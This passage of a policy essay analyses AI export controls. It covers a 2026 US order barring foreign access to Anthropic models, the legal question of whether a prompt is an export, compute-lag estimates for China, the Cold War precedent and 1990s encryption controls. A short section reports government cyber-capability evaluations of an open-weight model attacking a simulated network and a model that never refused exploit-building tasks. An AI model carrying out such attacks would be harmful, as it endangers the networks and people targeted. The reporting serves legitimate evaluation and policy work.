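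The government also put informal pressure on OpenAI in the same period. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked the company to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed and called this a short-term step. Outsiders lost early access to the model without any licence requirement that they could have read or challenged.

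### Why Americans lost access too

A company that hosts a model typically has each customer's email address, payment details and IP address, but none of these proves citizenship. A French student in Boston has an American IP address and perhaps an American bank card, while an American journalist in Paris may appear to be a foreigner. The order barred the student but not the journalist. A passport check would wrongly exclude foreign citizens with US permanent residency, whom the order did not bar.

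Business customers made the problem worse because many of them connect a model to their own software through an API, so Anthropic may receive a request without knowing which employee is behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections, including automated agents, and to identify which foreign staff could reach the models, even indirectly.

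Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order gave it no time to build one. With a few months' notice, it might have required identity documents. Americans could have kept their access, but only by proving their citizenship. Refugees with permanent residency but no valid passport would have had trouble, and so would journalists who prefer to keep their names off an account.

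Foreigners would have remained cut off in any case. A total shutdown may even have been better for them, because it gave Anthropic's American customers a strong reason to want the order lifted. An order barring particular countries would have been much easier to follow, because providers already check location, though imperfectly.

### Who was affected, and how badly

The order did not apply to Anthropic's other models. An aid group in Nairobi that used Fable 5 to translate documents could switch to Opus 4.8 the same evening and might hardly notice the difference. But Greenberg Traurig warned that organisations with stricter procedures might need to check data-handling rules and customer commitments before moving work to a different model.

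The loss was greater for people who needed the newest models, most clearly security defenders. CEPA reports that Anthropic showed the disputed research to Katie Moussouris, a well-known cybersecurity expert, who concluded that "the Fable 5 export controls harm US cybersecurity". A model that is good at finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs saves defenders time. An attacker with another capable model lost nothing. Moussouris gave her judgement at Anthropic's request, but the basic point does not depend on it. Mythos 5 was then available only for defensive work, and the order took it away from every defender who had it.

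Canada's government was among those that lost access. According to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026), it had received access to Mythos earlier in June, and Canadian commentators took the order as proof of the risk of depending on American technology. When Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was still working with the US government on restoring Mythos 5 to its wider group of partners, including those abroad.

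The order harmed foreign employees most directly. Rozenshtein points out that barring Anthropic's foreign staff could stop some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards from working on them. The order was also harsher on foreign employees than 4E091 had been. In 2025 BIS had exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or its listed allies, so a Chinese engineer at Anthropic could have worked with controlled weights without a licence. In June 2026 the same engineer could not lawfully send the model a prompt until the exemption of 26 June.

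Independent AI safety researchers outside the United States could not test Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, a period that covered the entire dispute over its safeguards. Their findings might have helped settle the dispute.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department could require a licence for giving a foreigner access to a hosted model only if its powers over exports cover such access. That depends on several points of law.

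The letter was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice that BIS can send without publishing a rule or asking for comments. BIS regularly sends such letters to chip exporters, usually about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No previous letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

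Commerce cited two powers in the order. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second covers goods that might reach military-intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia. That power is a poor fit for an order that also barred Canadians, and Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would support.

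Commerce named the models themselves as the controlled item. Mayer Brown considers this the first time that the department had treated a model, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A control on weights would have affected some of Anthropic's employees but almost none of its users, because users of a hosted model never receive its weights.

The next question is whether a user receives that item. If the user is a foreigner in the United States, Commerce has to show a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that theoretical or potential access is not enough. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees an answer and learns little about how the model works. If the user is abroad, Commerce can argue that something crossed the border, but only the answer did. BIS's advisory opinions treat remote use of both software and rented compute as outside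 the agency's rules when no technology or source code is transferred.

Harvard Law Review also compares using a hosted model to receiving object code, the machine-readable form in which companies normally distribute programs. BIS does not count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like the original source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release of source code, it is hard to see why a conversation with a model should be a release of the model. The comparison helps only users inside the country, because sending either source code or object code abroad can be an export.

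Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks one model a huge number of questions and trains another on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of a model's ability, access begins to resemble a transfer of technology. But distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary user asks, so a limit on the volume of use would address it more directly than a ban on foreigners, without affecting a doctoral student's account.

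A narrower argument, which Commerce did not make in the letter, is that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers, and each produced information, in at least one category, that would probably count as controlled technical data under US arms export rules. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not build anything to check whether the answers were accurate.

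I find no difficulty in principle there: 

an answer containing a controlled design does the same harm as a leaked blueprint. But this supports blocking certain answers, and a translated witness statement is not one of them. It would also put providers in a difficult position, since they cannot reliably check each answer against the control lists or confirm who is reading it. A cautious company might respond by refusing more foreign customers.

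The exemption for published material gives Anthropic a possible defence, because Fable 5 was open to the general public. But this defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model, since Anthropic can hardly have published to them something they never received. It is also hard to say whether the model's individual answers count as published, since each goes to one person and may contain something that nobody has published before.

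Sanctions law has a related exemption for "informational materials", but Commerce did not rely on sanctions law. American courts considered similar questions about software, speech and export control in the cryptography cases of the 1990s.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, raised these questions in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to strike down the order, arguing that Congress had not granted the power to issue it. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. According to Rasser, Legion told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

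Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, ending most of what the company wanted the court to stop. Courts often dismiss such cases unless the government seems likely to repeat its action. On 23 July, Rasser still described the legal question as unsettled.

Commerce has the weaker argument where ordinary users are concerned. The House of Representatives evidently also thought BIS lacked power over remote access, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act to grant that power. But a provider that ignores such a letter risks heavy penalties while it waits for a court to rule. Anthropic complied within hours, and any other company would probably do the same.

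### Where companies choose not to offer their models

Most people in excluded countries could not have used Fable 5 even before 12 June. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish lists of where they offer their models, and in 2025 mainland China, Russia and Iran were missing from all three. Sanctions keep American companies out of Iran without authorisation and also cover certain cloud-based services in Russia. Leaving China off their lists is largely the companies' own decision.

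In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from places it did not support, including China. Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its Azure cloud. If US law had required the block, Microsoft would have had to stop as well.

Anthropic went further in September 2025, announcing that it would refuse any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, wherever the organisation operates. It argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that such companies could use its models to help military programmes or train competing models.

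The ownership test resembles OFAC's rule on entities owned by sanctioned people, but it applies to companies that are not on any sanctions list. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese parent company fails it. A Chinese rights group registered in Berlin probably passes, since charities do not usually have owners. A Chinese citizen living in Berlin can open a personal account like anyone else there, though the June order would have barred them.

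Google has restricted its Gemini API by location. The result for a lecturer in Shanghai is much the same with all three companies, although they could open their services to most Chinese universities without US government permission.

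## How far the controls slow dangerous capabilities

Denying a lecturer in Shanghai a chip or a chatbot could serve either of two aims, which officials often merge. One is to hold back China's total AI capacity, meaning how good its best models are and how many copies it can run. The other is to keep a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into company networks, away from small groups in any country.

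A country's progress depends partly on how much compute it has relative to its rival, but a criminal group needs only enough compute to make an attack possible. That amount falls every year, whether or not the group gets more chips.

### The delay for a rival state

Suppose a rival has 1/k of the leader's compute. Both countries' compute grows g-fold a year, and better methods let everyone get e times as much out of the same compute each year. Each country's effective compute then grows by a factor of g × e a year, and the rival reaches the leader's present level once that growth has made up the factor of k. The lag T, in years, follows from

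(g × e)^T = k, so T = ln k / ln(g × e).

With k = 8, g = 4 and e = 3, the lag is 2.08 / 2.48 = 0.84 years, or about ten months. Because the lag grows with the logarithm of k, each halving of the rival's compute adds only about three months at these rates.

Those values are illustrative, but 2026 estimates can replace two of them, k and g. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, including Chinese-made chips. That makes k about 7.2. For g, Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a faster rate for the world's total capacity, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. With k = 7.2, g = 2.5 and e still at 3, the lag is about twelve months.

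The value of k depends on how China's compute is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the five largest US cloud and internet companies own over 70 percent of global AI compute, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled or rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and puts China's compute at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, out of about 20 million worldwide. On Epoch AI's figures, if China's only new chips came from Huawei, its leading chip designer, it would add compute about 25 times more slowly in 2026 than Nvidia's customers.

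| How China's compute is counted | k | Lag with g = 2.5 and e = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | 7 | 12 months |
| Chips that companies own, without smuggled or rented ones | 14 | 16 months |
| All chips China can use, including smuggled and rented ones | 6 | 11 months |
| Huawei's output in 2026 against Nvidia's | 25 | 19 months |

Stanford's growth rate would shorten each lag by about an eighth. The value of e is harder to measure and changes the lags more. In the first row, e = 2 gives a lag of almost 15 months and e = 5 gives a little over 9.

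The model assumes that both countries' compute grows at the same rate, which may be wrong. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Using that ratio, k would be about 100 and the lag about 27 months. The model also leaves out how each country divides its compute. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers, while a Chinese company can put scarce chips into a few training runs. Nor does the model account for the effort a follower saves by reading the leader's published research or by distillation.

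The controls probably caused only part of the lag, since China would probably have had less compute than the United States even without them. The delay they caused is ln(k with controls / k without) / ln(g × e). If China has a seventh of the American total and would have had a third without the controls, they added about five months. The third is a guess, since nobody can observe how much compute China would have had without the controls.

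### Where China gets its compute

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents consists of about 900,000 from Chinese designers, 460,000 from legal purchases abroad, 450,000 from smuggling and just over a million rented in other countries. A second ChinaTalk analyst reached nearly the same total from the compute that Chinese models seem to need. ChinaTalk trusts the figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

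Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of smuggling, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the compute in the country. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch estimated the quantity in two ways. It first added up the diverted chips reported in indictments and the press, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled this up by assuming that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. It then estimated how many dealers sell banned chips in China and how many each sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

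The agreement is encouraging, but both methods draw on some of the same press reports. The researchers also largely guessed the detection rate, using tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides. Trade records are a separate check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

If a third of the compute in China is smuggled, perfect enforcement would have lengthened the modelled lag by a little over two months, or perhaps four months at the top of Epoch AI's range.

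Renting US compute through the cloud may matter as much. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is roughly everything that cloud companies had available for rent, so it is a limit on what China could have rented. King thinks the lower figure, which comes from reported deals, is closer to the truth. ChinaTalk estimates 600,000 to 1.8 million.

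If the November 2026 rule ended all of this renting, the modelled lag would grow by just under three months, based on ChinaTalk's numbers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data between countries. This reason seems weak, because a run inside one Malaysian data centre needs to exchange little data with China while it is under way.

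Huawei cannot yet fill the gap left by the export controls. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as the four-year-old H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

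### How far Chinese models trail

If compute alone determined quality, the best Chinese models should be about a year behind. Most measurements put them closer than that.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

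The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the result. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some private, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test. Epoch AI, an outside group, gets a figure similar to CAISI's. It finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

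Reports of near parity often measure the gap in percentages rather than months. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites Stanford's index, which puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A percentage gap is a poor guide to the lag in months when both models score near the top of the scale. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored over 94 percent on three mathematics contests. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

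The gap between Chinese and American models became more uneven across tasks when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest expert mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90 percent. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Any single figure for the lag therefore depends heavily on which tasks it covers.

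The latest estimate returns to a longer lag. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and named export controls as one of the causes.

Under the formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to a rival with about a third of the leader's compute, not a seventh. Chinese developers have got more from their chips than the formula predicts, because of some of the factors it leaves out. The comparison also covers only released models. If American laboratories hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the true gap is wider.

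### The delay for a small group

The second aim needs a different calculation. Take a group with a fixed amount of compute, C, that wants an ability which now takes R to train. Better methods reduce the requirement e-fold a year, so after t years it is R / e^t. The group can afford it when that equals C, which happens after

t = ln(R/C) / ln e years.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year (e = 3), a hundredfold shortfall lasts about 4.2 years. The largest cluster that a Chinese customer can rent without a licence can perform 1/43 of 10^26 operations in a ninety-day run, so a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would be about 3.4 years away for that customer.

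But in practice, the wait lasts either the years until the group can train a model with that ability itself or the months until a developer publishes the weights of one, whichever is shorter.

For cyberattacks, open-weight models now lag closed models by only a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the gap in general capabilities has averaged four months since January 2026.

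*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of the capabilities a group can get for free. The two institutes had Kimi K3, which Moonshot planned to publish with open weights, attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. The network was an easier target than a well-run company because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way through. In another test, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target software in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20.

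Safeguards help little once a model's weights are public, and they may have gaps even before anyone removes them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese open-weight model never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

Hardware is still a modest obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so an 8-bit copy needs the memory of 35 H100s, which in practice means five eight-chip servers. Renting them costs $80 an hour at two dollars per chip-hour, a rate that the policy analyst Gregory Allen used in congressional testimony for a similar chip. A criminal group can pay that, and a poorly funded rights group might be able to pay it for an afternoon.

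Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories, so anything that slows those laboratories also delays when a criminal can download a model with a given ability. A chip rule aimed at a laboratory such as Moonshot may therefore hinder small groups more than a rule that stops those groups from buying chips.

### Do the controls work?

People who think the controls slow dangerous capabilities can point to the number of AI chips China can make. US rules keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in most leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei in 2026, but new Chinese high-bandwidth memory supplies only about 240,000 of them. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in during 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile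 to run out this year.

Buyers behave as if chips are scarce. Smuggled ones can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (January 2026) described Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations about overtaking the United States. Such statements are good evidence of a shortage, but they don't show how many months it delays Chinese AI development, and executives who want government support have a reason to stress it.

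The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. In the delay model, those sales would roughly double ChinaTalk's total and cut the lag by about four months. The article overstates Huawei's weakness when it says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a 26-fold increase would match Nvidia's output this year.

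Critics of the controls point out that Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier. Over half the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is smuggled or rented, which suggests that the rules had serious gaps where it mattered. Critics add that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. At least on paper, Huawei overtook Nvidia in the past year as China's main source of AI computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams 2026) suggests that cheap open models may be undermining the American bet on having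 the best models.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Critics often cite DeepSeek's V3 model, whose final training run cost only about $5.6 million. Allen points out that this figure excludes the hundreds of experiments beforehand. DeepSeek also trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule and could sell in China until October 2023, so the model is little evidence of how well the tighter rules that followed work. The turn to Huawei is also partly Beijing's choice, since China restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip when the United States allowed its sale again in July 2025. Chinese developers still have reasons to prefer American hardware for training, above all the bugs and poor documentation of Chinese chip software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

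The two cases mostly explain different observations. Scarcity explains the smuggling, the high prices and the search for data centres abroad, none of which would make sense if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful. Leakage and efficient engineering explain why model quality has suffered less than the compute figures would suggest. The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than they have delayed its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones while the United States kept a large advantage in total compute, and argued that this advantage would matter for the economy and for security.

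That is a real benefit against a state running millions of AI agents at once, but a smaller one against the first appearance of a dangerous ability, which takes only one good model. A better test of the controls will come in 2027 and 2028, when Huawei can no longer draw on stockpiled foreign memory chips. If the measured lag has not grown by then, it will be much harder to argue that the controls have a large effect.

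### The Cold War precedent

The longest-running comparable export controls were those of the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. CoCom had up to 17 members and was not based on a treaty.

Galeev and Sastry conclude in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that "for all intents and purposes, it worked". Lind and Mastanduno are more doubtful in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They say CoCom clearly failed if its goal was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military equal, but that controls plausibly helped if the goal was only to preserve a Western lead. The best-known figure comes from Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort. He estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead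 of two to five years. Mountain was judging his own programme, and he credited the controls with only part of that lead.

Both pairs agree that Soviet agents and front companies obtained a great deal of banned equipment. In the most notorious case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied advanced milling machinery that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Both also stress how badly the Soviet economy used what it acquired. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer.

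This makes CoCom a poor guide to what controls can do against China. If the Soviet Union lagged mainly because its economy could not absorb foreign technology, the same controls should achieve less against a country whose companies can. Unlike the Soviet Union, China also has a large export market, foreign-trained engineers, and rare earth minerals that it can withhold in retaliation.

The length of the delay also depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it doubled only every two years in the delay model, roughly the traditional pace of improvement in chips, a sevenfold shortage would last more than five years. At current AI growth rates, the shortage lasts about twelve months. Even a control as tight as CoCom at its best would therefore cause a shorter delay today.

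### What denying small users adds

Suppose BIS let Chinese universities and independent groups have 28,000 more H100s, 1 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of the country's compute. That would supply more than 400 groups with 64 chips each. Even if all the chips ended up in a leading laboratory, China's compute would rise by only 1 percent and the modelled lag would shrink by less than two days (ln 1.01 / ln 7.5 years).

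Smugglers could pose as universities and accumulate chips through small purchases, and Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes a college student who carried six chips. But two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list: the indictment of several people at the server maker Supermicro, and press reports about chips missing from a Singaporean company's data centres. The true share of large schemes is probably lower, because small ones may escape notice more often. Still, moving 660,000 H100s in lots of 64 would take more than 10,000 orders, and a seller who saw thousands of new research groups appear would have reason to be suspicious.

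A small order is less reassuring for the second aim, because eight chips could be enough for a small group to misuse a modest published model. But refusing those chips to a university in Khartoum does not stop a criminal elsewhere who rents the same hardware or uses a stolen account. A ban by country delays misuse only if the dangerous users are in that country and have no other way to get the computing power.

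The case for restricting small users is stronger for the newest hosted models. In the months before an open-weight model catches up, an account can give someone an ability that no downloadable model offers, and defenders can use that time to repair their systems. Even then, shutting out a rights group that translates witness statements adds no protection against dangerous requests that the provider's safeguards already block, and an attacker in a permitted country can still make the requests that the safeguards miss.

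Controls on small users may even weaken the rest of the system. Lind and Mastanduno found that CoCom's lists grew over time, which made them harder to enforce and encouraged members to defect. In its early years CoCom restricted typewriters. BIS must make a similar choice about how to use its licensing officers, because each application for eight chips at a Brazilian university takes time that they could spend on orders large enough to change the lag.

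## Cryptography export controls and what they achieved

CoCom mostly restricted machines, but in the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption software, which anyone could copy for almost nothing. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government dropped most of these controls in 2000. They had slowed the use of encryption, mainly by ordinary people, and they left weaknesses in the web that attackers could still exploit in 2015. Critics of AI export controls often cite this case as proof that restricting software is futile, but the evidence is mixed.

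### Weak keys for export

Until late 1996, US law classed strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required the State Department's approval. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the policy was meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, judged how each product would affect its work.

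Products with weak encryption were easier to export. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if they used one of two named algorithms with a 40-bit key. If a program used public-key encryption to exchange those keys, the numbers used in the exchange could be no longer than 512 bits. The council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit figure and thought it was probably a political compromise.

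Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. At a billion guesses a second, trying every key takes

2^40 / 10^9 ≈ 1,100 seconds, or about 18 minutes

2^56 / 10^9 ≈ 7.2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.3 years

2^128 / 10^9 ≈ 3.4 × 10^29 seconds, or about 10^22 years.

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. Even the slower computers of the time could break a 40-bit key. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke one in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second.

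Many companies responded by selling weak encryption to everyone. Netscape offered a strong version of its web browser in American shops and a 40-bit version for download. Most Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often wouldn't. US law did not limit encryption at home, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the Clinton administration used export rules to influence domestic products, knowing that most companies did not want to pay for two versions.

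Banks could use strong encryption abroad, and the State Department usually approved it for foreign offices of American companies. The council describes no similar practice for universities or rights groups. Even companies could wait a long time. One had spent more than a year seeking permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had called approval a formality.

### PGP and the printed book

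Rights groups could get strong encryption free from Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote in 1991. Someone else posted it to an internet discussion group, and copies soon spread abroad. In March 1996 a human rights network in the Balkans wrote to thank Zimmermann. Police in Zagreb had seized the network's computers to identify people who had complained about the police, but PGP had kept the files unreadable.

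By 1993 Zimmermann was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. According to the National Research Council, the government cared about a free program because 20 million copies abroad might threaten national security, even though two copies posed no plausible threat.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In *Author's preface to the book*, Zimmermann (1995) admits that most of the volume is "boring source code" and says that civil liberties were at stake. The State Department had not approved the book for export, but foreign distributors sold it anyway. *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995) describes how a mathematician at the University of Bremen then scanned the pages and rebuilt the program with character-recognition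 software. PGP Inc. later published version 5.0 as books too. According to *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997), copies went to Europe legally and readers there turned them back into software.

The engineer Philip Karn tested the same distinction by asking the State Department about Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*. The department allowed him to export the book but not a disk with the same code on it. The council defends this decision on the grounds that typing in the code takes effort and introduces errors, and that a policy of denial works by putting up several partial barriers. Scanning had made this barrier very low, however, and the council also concludes that controls pushed to such extremes look "manifestly ridiculous".

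### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. She later struck down the State Department's licensing rules and then the Commerce Department rules that replaced them.

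In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one on 6 May. The majority held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expressive, which is a narrower claim than the slogan "code is speech". It therefore found that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that they were unconstitutional because they gave officials unlimited discretion and applicants too few safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not take a refusal to court.

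The panel expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code. It also left open the possibility of a licensing system with strict procedural safeguards, or a ban on publishing something that would directly and immediately endanger national security. The government had not argued that Snuffle posed such a danger.

This opinion is no longer binding precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. She ruled against Bernstein in 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal stake needed to challenge the new rules.

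Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* says he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students to his class. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

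Junger lost in the district court but won his appeal in April 2000. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the export rules, but returned the case to the district court to consider the amended version. The judges said that courts must still consider what code does when weighing a regulation, and that national security can outweigh free speech. But the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would directly reduce them. Unlike the Bernstein opinion, the Junger decision still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

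### How the rules loosened

In late 1996 President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. For the next two years, companies could export 56-bit products after a one-time review. They first had to promise to build or market products with key recovery, which lets a third party unlock a user's data (Federal Register, 1996). The administration hoped to get guaranteed access to encrypted data in exchange for allowing longer keys.

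That bargain did not last. In 1998 the administration relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, allowed exports of stronger products to more kinds of customer, and backed away from key recovery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries the United States listed as supporting terrorism.

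The final rules, issued in January 2000, exempted publicly available source code under section 740.13(e), as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* describes. Programmers could post such code online without a licence if they notified the government. Posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, so a student in Tehran could get the code even though a company could not send it to her.

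Encryption controls still exist, but they now rarely stop anyone from publishing. Companies classify their products and file reports for some of them. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

### Why the government gave way

By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 products made outside the United States, in 35 countries including Iran and Russia. At least 167 of these used algorithms stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign products to be about as good as American ones on average.

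Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition, helped pay for that survey, which listed products but didn't measure how many people used them. The National Research Council had looked at brochures for some of the foreign products in the earlier count and found serious flaws, such as keys that could be a single character long. But it did not think American security products were better on average. It also cited a government study that found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. Foreign suppliers could serve customers who went looking for encryption, but they had not replaced the American word processors and browsers that most people used.

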